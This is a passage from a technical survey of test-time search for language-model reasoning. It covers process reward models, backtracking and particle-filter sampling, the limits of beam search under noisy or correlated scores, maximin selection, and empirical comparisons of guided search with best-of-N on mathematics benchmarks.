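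Every string in this example is still correct, so the scorer's mistakes reduce variety but not accuracy. A second task from the same paper shows how one-way sampling can fail to reach a correct answer at all. The policy writes blocks of four or five bits, and the last bit of each block is 0 if the earlier bits contain an even number of 1s. A string is correct if every block ends in 0. The second-to-last bit therefore determines whether the block succeeds, but to score it, the network has to compute whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which neural networks learn slowly. One bit later, it only has to check whether the block ended in 0.

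Partway through training, the scorer thus doesn't help with the decision itself but detects a mistake one step later. A sampler that can't go back chooses correctly half the time at each block, so it gets through ten blocks about once in 1,000 attempts. Written mathematics can have the same delay, as when a wrong equation looks plausible until the next line contradicts it.

A PRM's scores are consistent if each prefix's score equals the average score of its possible next prefixes, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that with consistent scores, the sampler's error depends on the size of the scoring errors and not on the number of steps. Training a PRM separately on each prefix's label does not ensure this consistency.

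### A random walk that can delete steps

Their remedy is an algorithm called VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It moves at random through the tree of prefixes and can delete the last step as well as add a new one. From a prefix *s*, it chooses between these moves:

- add step *a*, with weight π(*a* | *s*) × *V̂*(*s* ⊕ *a*)
- delete the last step, with weight *V̂*(*s*)

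Here π is the policy's probability for the step and *V̂* is the score. The algorithm divides each weight by the sum of the weights to get a probability. With exact values, the weights of the forward moves add up to the value of *s*, which is also the weight of the backward move. The walk therefore goes back half the time, and reaching the end of a 20-step solution takes about 20², or 400, moves.

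The walk is slow, but scoring errors in the middle of the tree cancel out. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix and its extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the policy's probability of the longer prefix times its score. If the scorer overrates that prefix, the walk enters it more often but also backs out of it more often. A finished solution has only one link, so the time the walk spends there depends only on the policy's probability of that solution and its final score. If an exact check provides that score, the finished solutions appear in the right proportions.

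Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if scores are always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of moves grows as *H*²(1 + ε)⁴, apart from logarithmic terms. A run may stop in the middle of a solution, so the algorithm may have to repeat the run up to about *H* times. With a scorer that is always within a factor of two, the guaranteed running time is 16 times longer than with an exact scorer, but the error no longer compounds with length.

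The theorem requires an exact check of finished solutions, such as a proof checker. Without one, a weaker result holds. If the scorer's relative errors are small on average along correct solutions, most correct solutions keep at least a modest fraction of the probability they should have. In this case, the bound on the number of moves grows as *H*⁵.

Both results also require small relative errors, a stricter condition than PRM training targets. Suppose exactly one string of 40 bits is correct, and the scorer returns 0 for every prefix of up to 20 bits and the exact value after that. Every score is within one millionth of the true value, but a search still has to guess the first 20 bits. A PRM trained to minimise squared error on rollouts could behave like this on hard problems, where early values are all close to zero.

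Rohatgi and colleagues trained the scorers on rollouts for most of their experiments. On the block task, VGB found correct strings faster than one-way sampling once the scorer had some training, and its lead grew with length. They also trained a small language model to write balanced brackets, mostly square ones, then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets. With about the same number of calls to the policy, VGB reached a combination of accuracy and variety that no setting of either of two block-by-block methods matched. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer than one-way sampling to the correct distribution of lengths, but the two were similar in the types of object and the number of distinct cases. VGB also wrote more coherent sentences without the letter "e", according to GPT-4o-mini. None of these tasks is mathematical reasoning, and VGB usually took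 more computation. The theorems also don't cover the practical version's rule of stopping at the first finished solution.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the method to continuous data. In a two-dimensional test with a known target, larger scoring errors slowed the walk but left its final accuracy about the same, as the theory predicts.

Particle filtering, the random selection method described earlier, can give similar guarantees without going back. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that with *N* particles, the gap between the output and the target distribution is at most

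√( *H*² *C* (*E* + 1) / *N* )

*C* is the ratio for a single step, as above, and *E* measures the scorer's error. The particles run in parallel, so the waiting time grows with *H* rather than *H*². But the bound is very conservative. For ten steps with *C* = 2 and *E* = 1, it requires 40,000 particles to bring the gap down to 0.1. Even with a perfect scorer, the number of particles the standard method needs grows at least as fast as √*H*.

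On MATH-500, 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most problems. Contrary to expectation, larger measured errors in the PRM often went with higher accuracy. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a theory of sampling may be the wrong tool for explaining such results, since reproducing the policy's mix of correct solutions is a stricter goal than finding one correct solution.

### How many candidates a noisy scorer can handle

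Beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes instead of sampling in proportion to their scores. Rohatgi and colleagues show that this can fail even with exact values when answers earn partial credit. Suppose strings of 20 bits earn 1/512 if they start with 1, and full credit if they start with 0 and end in ten zeros. A first bit of 0 has a value of only 1/1,024, so any beam of up to 512 prefixes eventually drops every prefix that starts with 0 and earns only 1/512. This can't happen if answers are either right or wrong and the search considers every possible next step, because a prefix with a positive value always has an extension that is worth at least as much.

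Picking the highest-scoring candidate creates another problem when scores are noisy. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* models a single round of selection among *n* candidates, only one of which is right. The right candidate's true score is higher than the others' by Δ. The scorer adds an independent error to each candidate's score, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

A normal error exceeds *z*σ with a probability of very roughly e^(−*z*²/2). Among *n* − 1 wrong candidates, about one should exceed *z*σ when (*n* − 1)e^(−*z*²/2) = 1, which gives *z* = √(2 ln(*n* − 1)). The best wrong candidate therefore gains a bonus of about

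σ √(2 ln(*n* − 1))

The right candidate is a single draw and gets no bonus on average. Its expected score stays ahead only while Δ is larger than the bonus, or in other words while

*n* < 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In the paper's version of beam search, each of *k* prefixes gets *k* next steps, so *n* = *k*² and the widest useful beam is the square root of the limit on *n*, rounded down.

| Δ/σ | Largest useful *n* | Beam width |
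|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

The model's most useful prediction is that improving the PRM should help far more than widening the search, because the limit grows very quickly with the quality of the scorer. The exact limits are less reliable, partly because the approximation is poor for small *n*. For 15 wrong candidates, it gives an average bonus of 2.33σ, but the true average is 1.74σ. With exact averages, a scorer with Δ/σ = 2.33 could handle about 60 wrong candidates rather than 15.

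The formula also doesn't show that a wider search does harm. At the limit, the right candidate and the best wrong one have about the same expected score, but choosing the top score is still much better than picking at random. With 16 candidates and Δ/σ = 2.33, the right one ranks first about 70% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Even at Δ/σ = 1, far past the supposed limit, it ranks first about 26% of the time. As long as the errors are independent and Δ is positive, choosing the top score is always better than picking at random. The paper itself calls its beam width a conservative lower bound, since a beam of width *k* loses the right prefix only if *k* wrong ones outrank it, and a lower bound on the safe width doesn't show where a wider search becomes harmful.

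The paper tested beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The scorers were the PRM from Math-Shepherd and perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the policy that wrote it. The search used either the PRM's score for the latest step or the perplexity of the whole text so far.

| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
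|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

With the same policy and algorithm, search helped when guided by the PRM but was useless or harmful when guided by perplexity. However, the baseline at width 1 is a single sample with no selection. Beam search at width 4 generates 16 next steps per round, so it should be compared with best-of-16 or a majority vote over 16 solutions, and the paper reports neither. The results therefore don't show that guided search is a good use of the compute.

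They don't test the formula either, because the paper never measured Δ or σ and inferred the useful widths from the same accuracies those widths were meant to predict. It also tried no beam wider than 4, so the predicted decline with a PRM never appeared. The decline does appear elsewhere, for example in beam searches by Zhou and colleagues, where Llama's accuracy with an ordinary PRM fell by almost half as the number of candidates grew.

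The losses with perplexity probably occur because wrong steps often score higher than right ones, which may happen because familiar, fluent wording is easy to predict. Independent noise is hard to reconcile with these losses, since selection should still beat a single sample under such noise. In 25 biology questions that Mistral got right with a single sample and wrong with a beam of width 4, the wrong solution consistently had the better score. The top two scores were within 0.1 of each other in 44% of the selections in that subject. Checking these margins in a small trial run is an easy way to see whether a scorer distinguishes between candidates, but it can't detect a scorer that rates wrong candidates well above right ones.

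### Repeated selection over a long solution

A search makes a selection at every step, while best-of-N makes only one. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, work out how often a greedy search picks a dead end, a prefix that can't lead to the correct answer, when a viable prefix is also available. Their proof sets a cutoff score. The search must fail if every viable prefix scores below the cutoff and at least one dead end scores above it. For *v* viable prefixes and *d* dead ends, this gives

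P(failure) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ᵛ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵈ]

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Γ is the largest score lead that any viable prefix has over any dead end before random noise is added. λ sets the cutoff. The inequality holds for every λ, so one can choose the value that gives the highest bound.

With eight candidates and Γ equal to σ, the probability of failure is at least 5.6% if four candidates are viable, and at least 35% if only one is. A weak policy makes failure more likely because it offers fewer viable prefixes and more dead ends that might score highly by chance. This limits how far a scorer can make up for a weak policy.

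These failures accumulate over the solution. If the search has at least a 5.6% chance of failing at each of ten steps, it avoids failure at all ten at most 56% of the time. Joo and Klabjan assume that the noise shrinks or stays the same as a solution goes on, in line with reports that PRMs are least reliable at early steps, so failures accumulate even without scores getting worse. A wider beam helps because a beam of width *w* fails only if at least *w* dead ends outrank every viable prefix. In the example with one viable prefix, a width of two lowers the bound from 35% to 21%.

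The theorem treats every dead end as final, but in written reasoning a policy can often correct a wrong step later. By Joo and Klabjan's definition, a prefix with a repairable mistake is still viable. The result therefore applies better to the Game of 24, where a bad first move can't be undone, than to a model that rechecks its work. It also gives a minimum for the greedy search's failures but no similar figure for best-of-N. Best-of-N avoids repeated selection, but the policy has to write a whole correct solution without the guidance that step scores can provide.

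### Errors that similar prefixes share

Both models of selection assume independent normal errors. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* argues that the errors are independent because the policy samples each candidate separately and the scorer evaluates it separately. But a trained PRM is a fixed function whose errors depend on what it has learned. If the policy often makes the same mistake and the PRM doesn't penalise it, every candidate with that mistake gets too high a score. Sampling more candidates then adds more copies of the mistake.

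Suppose again that one candidate is right and 15 are wrong, with Δ/σ = 2.33. The table compares independent scoring errors with the extreme case in which all 15 wrong candidates make the same mistake and share a single scoring error.

| Prefixes kept | Right one lost, independent errors | Right one lost, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 8 | 1% | 5% |

If the wrong candidates share the same scoring error, they get only one chance at a lucky score instead of 15, so a greedy search fails less often. But a wider beam no longer helps, because if one wrong candidate outranks the right prefix, they all do and fill the beam. The independent model therefore overstates both the danger of having many candidates and the protection of a wide beam. Real errors probably lie somewhere between the two cases, and neither paper measures how strongly they are correlated.

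Joo and Klabjan accept that their noise model leaves out shared errors and handle these separately, with a selection rule called maximin search. To keep *m* prefixes, it chooses the set with the highest

(sum of PRM scores) − *B* √( sum of *K*ᵢⱼ over all pairs )

*K*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of prefixes *i* and *j*, computed from the PRM's hidden states. It is 1 when they match and closer to 0 when they are very different. The sum counts each pair in both orders and each prefix with itself. If the PRM's error changes smoothly between similar prefixes and *B* limits the error's overall size, the penalty equals the largest total error the chosen set could have. The rule therefore picks the set with the best guaranteed quality, hence the name maximin.

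Suppose a search has to keep two of three prefixes. Two are rewordings of the same step, with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 and a similarity of 0.9. The third scores 0.80 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Ordinary beam search keeps the two rewordings. With *B* = 0.3, maximin search assigns that pair a value of 1.78 − 0.3√3.8, or about 1.20, and assigns the first and third prefixes 1.70 − 0.3√2.2, or about 1.26. It therefore keeps the first and third, so it still has an alternative if the repeated step is wrong.

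The penalty can rescue a viable prefix only if the prefix scores close to the dead ends and differs enough from them. Joo and Klabjan prove a condition of this kind. For example, take a beam of four with *B* = 0.3, where the dead ends have similarities of 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to the viable prefix. The penalty is then sure to keep dead ends from filling the beam if the viable prefix trails the lowest-scoring dead end by less than 0.18. But in mathematics, a right step and a wrong one may differ by a single digit, like "*w* = 6" and "*w* = 9" in the rectangle problem. If the hidden states hardly distinguish them, the penalty can't rescue the right one.

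### How maximin search performs

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small policies and a PRM of 1.5 billion parameters. The searches sampled four next steps from each prefix and kept a quarter of the resulting 16 or 64 candidates, so best-of-16 and best-of-64 are fair comparisons for generation. Their table of results uses "beam search" for a method without a PRM, which keeps the text that the policy itself finds most likely. The PRM-guided version appears there as SBS, for step-level beam search. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

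| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | Phi-3.5-mini, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search without a PRM | 72.2% | 75.2% | 53.6% | 53.0% |
| Best-of-N | 75.2% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| PRM-guided beam search | 72.4% | 76.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Maximin search | 76.8% | 78.8% | 63.8% | 70.2% |

PRM-guided beam search was no better than best-of-N in three of the four columns. Maximin search was the best method in all four, and choosing the prefixes added less than 1% to the running time of guided search. Maximin search's lead over best-of-N was 22 problems out of 500 in the last column, but only 2 to 10 in the first three, which could be chance.

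Joo and Klabjan report that maximin search achieves an average relative improvement of 17–35% over PRM-guided beam search. Results on the small AIME exams inflate this figure. With Qwen and 16 candidates, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of almost 90% but only two or three more problems out of 30. On the 2024 and 2025 exams, Qwen did exactly as well with best-of-N as with maximin search at both budgets. The gain on GSM8K was at most 1.8 points. The evidence that maximin search improves on ordinary guided search is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats best-of-N.

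To test how well maximin search resists errors, Joo and Klabjan added normal noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, PRM-guided beam search lost 12.7% of its noise-free accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. If these scores lie between 0 and 1, as PRM scores usually do, that much noise should hide most of the differences between them, so neither search can have relied heavily on them for these problems. The test also doesn't cover the shared errors that the penalty is meant to handle, because the noise was independent for each score.

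The choice of similarity measure seems to matter more. On the same 100 problems, maximin search solved 79% when Joo and Klabjan measured similarity by the angle between hidden states, but 74% when they used the ordinary distance. PRM-guided beam search solved 76%. Differences of a few problems are weak evidence, but they fit the theory, in which the penalty helps only if the PRM makes the same errors on prefixes it represents as similar.

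## Guided search against plain sampling on mathematics

Several teams have tested guided search on mathematics by keeping the policy fixed and changing only how it uses compute. Search matched plain sampling with a fraction of the compute in some tests, but used more compute without improving results in others. The results differ partly because the teams measured compute differently and chose different baselines.

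### What counts as a fair comparison

Most teams compare guided search with plain sampling at the same number of samples. This is fair only if the solutions are about equally long, and the choice of PRM can change their length. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, gave the same policy the same budget with two different PRMs and found that one led to nearly twice as many tokens. That PRM was trained on solutions averaging 333 tokens, compared with 237 for the other, which gave high scores to short answers even when they were wrong.

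Counting generated tokens or arithmetic operations solves this problem, but neither count measures waiting time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of giving a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model more compute on MATH-500. Letting it write longer solutions took fewer tokens than a majority vote over several solutions, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because its samples ran in parallel. The paper didn't test tree search, but tree search has to pause for scoring after every step, so matching methods by elapsed time would probably favor plain sampling.

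The choice of baseline matters at least as much as the unit of compute. Wei and colleagues note that papers on MCTS methods routinely report gains of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the policy writes one solution by always taking the most likely token. But almost any use of extra samples beats a single solution. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.8% of MATH-500 with one solution and 83.6% with a majority vote, which needs neither a search nor a scorer.

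Search and sampling should also use the same rule for picking the final answer. With Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, Liu and colleagues got 83.0% to 87.0% on MATH-500, depending on how they combined step scores and votes. With the Qwen team's PRM of the same size, the range was only 87.4% to 87.8%. Changing the selection rule alone can therefore shift accuracy by four points, which is as large as many of the reported differences between search and sampling.

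### Budget and difficulty

Charlie Snell and colleagues made one of the first detailed comparisons in 2024, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. Their policy was PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, and they tested it on MATH-500 with budgets of up to 256 samples. Both the best-of-N baseline and the searches chose final answers by a vote weighted by the PRM's scores.

Snell et al. first tried a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N sampling easily found wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset were too different from PaLM 2's, so they trained a new PRM on rollouts from their own policy.

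With this PRM, beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. Both are signs of over-optimization, which may explain why lookahead search did worst, since it optimizes the PRM's score hardest.

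Snell and colleagues then sampled 2,048 solutions to each question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the policy's success rate. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently better than best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

A search adds little when the policy already solves a problem in a few samples, and a scoring error can steer it away from an answer the policy would have found anyway. If the policy succeeds only 2% of the time, eight samples include a correct solution just 15% of the time, so a search has much more room to help. If the policy almost never proposes a step that the solution needs, a search can rarely select it.

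Choosing the best method and settings for each difficulty group almost matched best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, for instance 16 samples instead of 64. Snell and colleagues picked the settings on one half of the questions and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Grouping questions by the PRM's average score instead of by true success rates worked about as well at small budgets but lost some of the benefit at large ones.

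The fourfold saving doesn't include the compute needed to find out how hard each question is. Both ways of grouping the questions used 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest budget in the comparison. The result therefore shows how much a system could save if the difficulty were already known or took little compute to estimate.

### Search that spreads its budget

Wu and colleagues reported more favorable results in the same year with REBASE, the search that divides its budget among prefixes according to their scores. They compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations and used the same PRM throughout, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd data. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and, in the last column, how much more compute REBASE used than plain sampling for the same number of solutions.

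| Policy | Solutions | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | REBASE, best-of-N | REBASE, weighted vote | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 36.1% | 40.3% | 39.7% | 45.4% | 45.0% | 25% |
| Llemma-7B | 32 | 41.0% | 41.7% | 43.5% | 44.1% | 46.8% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 35.4% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41% |
| Llemma-34B | 8 | 39.9% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 43.6% | 42.9% | 16% |

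With the same selection rule, REBASE gained between 1.9 and 5.8 points. Its extra compute can't account for this, because REBASE also scored higher when plain sampling used far more compute. With Mistral-7B, a weighted vote over 256 ordinary samples reached 42.8%, below REBASE with 32 solutions, despite using more than six times as much compute. These compute figures appear to leave out the PRM, but that makes little difference when comparing REBASE with best-of-N.

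Wu and colleagues also proved why more samples eventually stop helping. As their number grows, a weighted vote settles on the answer *y* with the largest value of

Σ π(*r*, *y*) × ρ(*r*, *y*)

The sum covers every solution *r* that ends in *y*, π is the probability that the policy generates it, and ρ is its score. In ordinary majority voting, every ρ is 1. Suppose the policy gives the wrong answer 8 on 40% of its attempts and the right answer 5 on 35%. With enough samples, a majority vote will return 8. If solutions ending in 8 score 0.5 on average and those ending in 5 score 0.7, the totals are 0.20 and 0.245, so a weighted vote returns 5. If the average scores are 0.6 and 0.65, the weighted vote also returns 8, even with many samples.

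A search can get past this limit because it changes how often each of the policy's solutions appears. The results with Mistral-7B fit this explanation. A plain majority vote was right 44.1% of the time among REBASE's solutions and 36.1% among ordinary samples, so most of the improvement came before the final selection used any scores.

REBASE helped mainly on hard problems. On the two easiest of MATH's five difficulty levels, it did about as well as sampling, and its advantage came from the other three. The gains on GSM8K were also small, and with Mistral-7B, best-of-32 scored 89.4% with or without REBASE. In Wu and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, MCTS did worse than plain sampling at every compute budget.

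### How the best method depends on the policy and the scorer

Both these studies used one PRM for all their search experiments. Liu and colleagues tested seven PRMs with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and policy models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They compared best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search (which splits the budget among separate subtrees) with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples.

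The ranking of the methods depended on the PRM. With PRMs from Skywork and the Qwen team, the searches generally beat best-of-N on MATH-500. With the Math-Shepherd PRM and two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, best-of-N was usually better, and search with Llama-3.1-8B did even worse than majority voting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs scoring solutions unlike those they were trained on. Scoring errors do more damage in a search because the PRM influences every step. Search was more accurate with PRMs that were better at finding errors in written solutions.

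The best method also changed with the size of the policy and the difficulty of the problem. Liu and colleagues defined difficulty by the policy's own success rate, with fixed cutoffs. Equal-sized groups would have been of little use for a strong policy such as Qwen2.5-72B, which solves 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time. Three of five such groups would have contained only easy problems.

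| Policy size | Easy (success rate above 50%) | Medium (10–50%) | Hard (below 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7–32 billion | Diverse tree search | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

The paper's title refers to a less informative comparison. With 512 samples per problem, Llama-3.2-1B solved 72.2% of MATH-500, only four problems more than the 71.4% that Llama-3.1-405B solved with one attempt at each. On the 2024 AIME, the small model solved 10.0% and the large one 23.3%.

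Liu and colleagues' other main reported gains come from a "compute-optimal" strategy, which uses whichever method works best and so may be best-of-N. With a 72-billion-parameter PRM, this strategy raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 83.6% with majority voting to 91.0%, compared with 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Much of the gain thus came from using a PRM about ten times the size of the policy, and the figures don't show how much tree search contributed.

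### Greedy search in the Qwen team's tests

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team tested greedy selection with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sampling eight candidates for every step. With their 72-billion-parameter PRM, greedy selection did slightly better than best-of-8 with an ORM of the same size. This comparison changed both the scorer and the method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Cinquin and colleagues later wrote that the Qwen team had found greedy search generally inferior to best-of-N, which is more negative than the team's own account.

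Changing the scorer made a modest difference to greedy search, which solved an average of 63.5% of problems across seven problem sets with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and 62.2% with Skywork's. The Qwen team noted that the highest-scoring step isn't always correct and suggested searches that can backtrack. They also argued that value models suit search better than PRMs that judge correctness.

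### A test on 23 problem sets

In 2025, Cinquin and colleagues made a broader comparison on 23 problem sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME exams. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a Qwen model trained for mathematics, with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. The table shows each method's mean accuracy and how many tokens it generated relative to best-of-8. The *p*-values compare each method's accuracy with that of best-of-8.

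| Method | Mean accuracy | *p*-value | Relative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by last step score | 72.7% | – | 1.0 |
| Beam search, cumulative scores | 71.9% | 0.189 | 2.6 |
| Beam search, latest score | 71.8% | 0.126 | 2.5 |
| Greedy, 6 next steps | 71.6% | 0.043 | 0.7 |
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 0.987 | 10.9 |
| Greedy, 20 next steps | 71.2% | 0.039 | 2.3 |
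| Greedy, adaptive sampling | 70.5% | 0.012 | 1.1 |
| Best-first search, favoring depth | 48.1% | below 0.001 | 8.3 |
| Pass@8 (perfect selection) | 79.8% | – | 1.0 |

No search method beat best-of-8 on average, although most generated more text. Beam search used enough tokens for about 20 complete solutions, and MCTS enough for 87. Best-first search, which can backtrack, did far worse than greedy selection, mainly because it often failed to reach an answer. This form of backtracking therefore does not fix the weaknesses the Qwen team described.

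The *p*-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each method, the test takes the difference from best-of-8 on every problem set, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. A *p*-value below 0.05 means that a result this lopsided would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. By this standard, majority voting and greedy search were worse than best-of-8. The results for beam search and MCTS were compatible with no difference, though this doesn't prove that the methods are equal. Some of the problem sets are also so small that one question can change accuracy by several points, as on two Chinese college-entrance exams, where it changes by about seven.

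The mean for MCTS is also misleading because one set pulls it down. On the science and mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, MCTS scored 31.7% while best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%, so MCTS gained less than half a point while using eleven times as many tokens. The signed-rank test gives little weight to the size of one extreme difference, which is why its *p*-value is so high.

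The averages may also hide a benefit on very hard problems. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams together, MCTS solved 15 of 60 problems and beam search with cumulative scores solved 14, compared with 9 for best-of-8. The eight samples included a correct solution to only 13 problems, so no way of choosing among them could have matched MCTS. But 87 samples would probably have included correct solutions to more problems, and these counts are small. On a larger set of olympiad problems, best-of-8 was slightly ahead, with 48.4% against 47.9% for MCTS and 46.1% for beam search.

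The gap between best-of-8 and pass@8 suggests a problem with the scorer. For about 7% of problems, averaged over the sets, the policy generated at least one correct solution but best-of-8 selected a wrong one. Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the PRM's step scores predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, whose problems the PRM was trained on, than on most other sets.

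They conclude that the PRM becomes unreliable at early steps, which would explain why search gains so little. The falling correlation is weaker evidence of unreliability than it may seem, because a solution can be sound at step three and go wrong at step eight. Even a perfect scorer would predict the final answer less well from the start of a solution than from its end. To separate the PRM's errors from this unavoidable uncertainty, one would have to compare its scores with the success rates of many rollouts from the same prefixes.

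The study covers one policy, one PRM and small budgets. The policy already solved over 95% of the problems in several sets, which left little room for improvement. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results with other PRMs that have the same weaknesses. Joo and Klabjan tried to make search less sensitive to scoring errors, and report that their maximin selection outperformed outcome- and step-level baselines in 14 of 16 settings.

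### Beam search on open-ended questions

Voting on answers doesn't work for open-ended questions, so the choice of answer depends entirely on the scorer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search on 200 medical and 200 science questions, each with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge was a prompted language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B in these results, rather than a trained PRM. It used the rubric to estimate how likely each partial answer was to become a good one. A larger model then graded the finished answers against the same rubric, and the table gives these grades in percent.

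| Policy and subject | One answer | Beam, 4 candidates, 1 kept | Beam, 8 candidates, 2 kept | Beam, 20 candidates, 5 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

Scores rose with the budget in every row, but for Llama on science questions, even the largest search did no better than a single answer. A second judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave lower scores than Qwen3 in all twelve beam searches.

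A single answer is a weak baseline here too, and best-of-N is a better one. Averaged over the eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, best-of-4 scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer. Beam search with four candidates per step, which generates a similar amount of text, scored 0.9 points lower than a single answer. With 20 candidates per step, beam search gained 10.5 points on average, while best-of-40 gained 17.2 with twice as many samples. Choosing among finished answers was clearly better at the smallest budget. The judge also had the grader's rubric, an advantage it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

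### Policies that reason at length

There is much less evidence about policies trained to write long chains of reasoning. These models often try an approach and abandon it, so a low-scoring step may be part of a solution that the model is about to repair. The boundaries between steps are also less clear.

*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) avoids the second problem by scoring blocks of text, whose size is tuned on separate validation problems. Scoring after every token would take more compute and give the scorer's errors more chances to build up. The paper reports that, with reasoning models, beam search over blocks makes better use of extra compute than an earlier block-by-block search, whose candidates can become too similar because they share a prefix. This result compares two kinds of search and doesn't by itself show that either beats best-of-N.

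Liu and colleagues also tested two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.4% to 95.2% on MATH-500 and from 63.3% to 83.3% on the 2024 AIME, a gain of six problems out of 30. These results again come from the compute-optimal strategy, so they show that extra samples and a scorer can still help a reasoning model, but not that tree search is the best way to use them.

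Training made a larger difference than search on the hardest problems. With the compute-optimal strategy and a PRM ten times its size, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B solved 36.7% of the 2024 AIME problems. The reasoning model of the same size solved 63.3% with one solution per problem. Search might have even less to correct in current frontier models, which are far stronger than any of the policies in these comparisons.

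### Why the results disagree

The policy's strength relative to the problems explains much of the difference between studies. Wu and colleagues' policies solved only 29–33% of MATH-500 with one solution per problem, so search had plenty of room to help, whereas Cinquin and colleagues' policy reached 87.0% on MATH with a majority vote over eight samples. Within their own studies, Snell, Wu and Liu and their colleagues all found search more useful on problems that were harder for the policy, up to a point.

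In the theory from the previous section, a weak policy makes a search more likely to fail. The two findings are compatible if a weak policy hurts best-of-N even more.

How well the scorer fits the policy also matters, and may explain why PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data guided search well for Wu and colleagues but badly for Liu and colleagues. The solutions in that dataset came from a Mistral model fine-tuned on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their Mistral and Llemma policies on MetaMath too, so their PRM probably scored solutions similar to those it was trained on. Liu and colleagues' policies were general-purpose Llama and Qwen models. Wu and colleagues' scorer was also almost five times larger, so fit may not be the whole explanation.

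The MCTS results conflict because the two studies differed in how much compute they gave MCTS and in whether they scored unfinished solutions. In Wu and colleagues' study, MCTS lost to sampling at roughly equal compute, with the PRM scoring unfinished solutions. In Cinquin and colleagues' study, MCTS roughly tied with best-of-8 while using eleven times as many tokens, and only finished solutions were scored.

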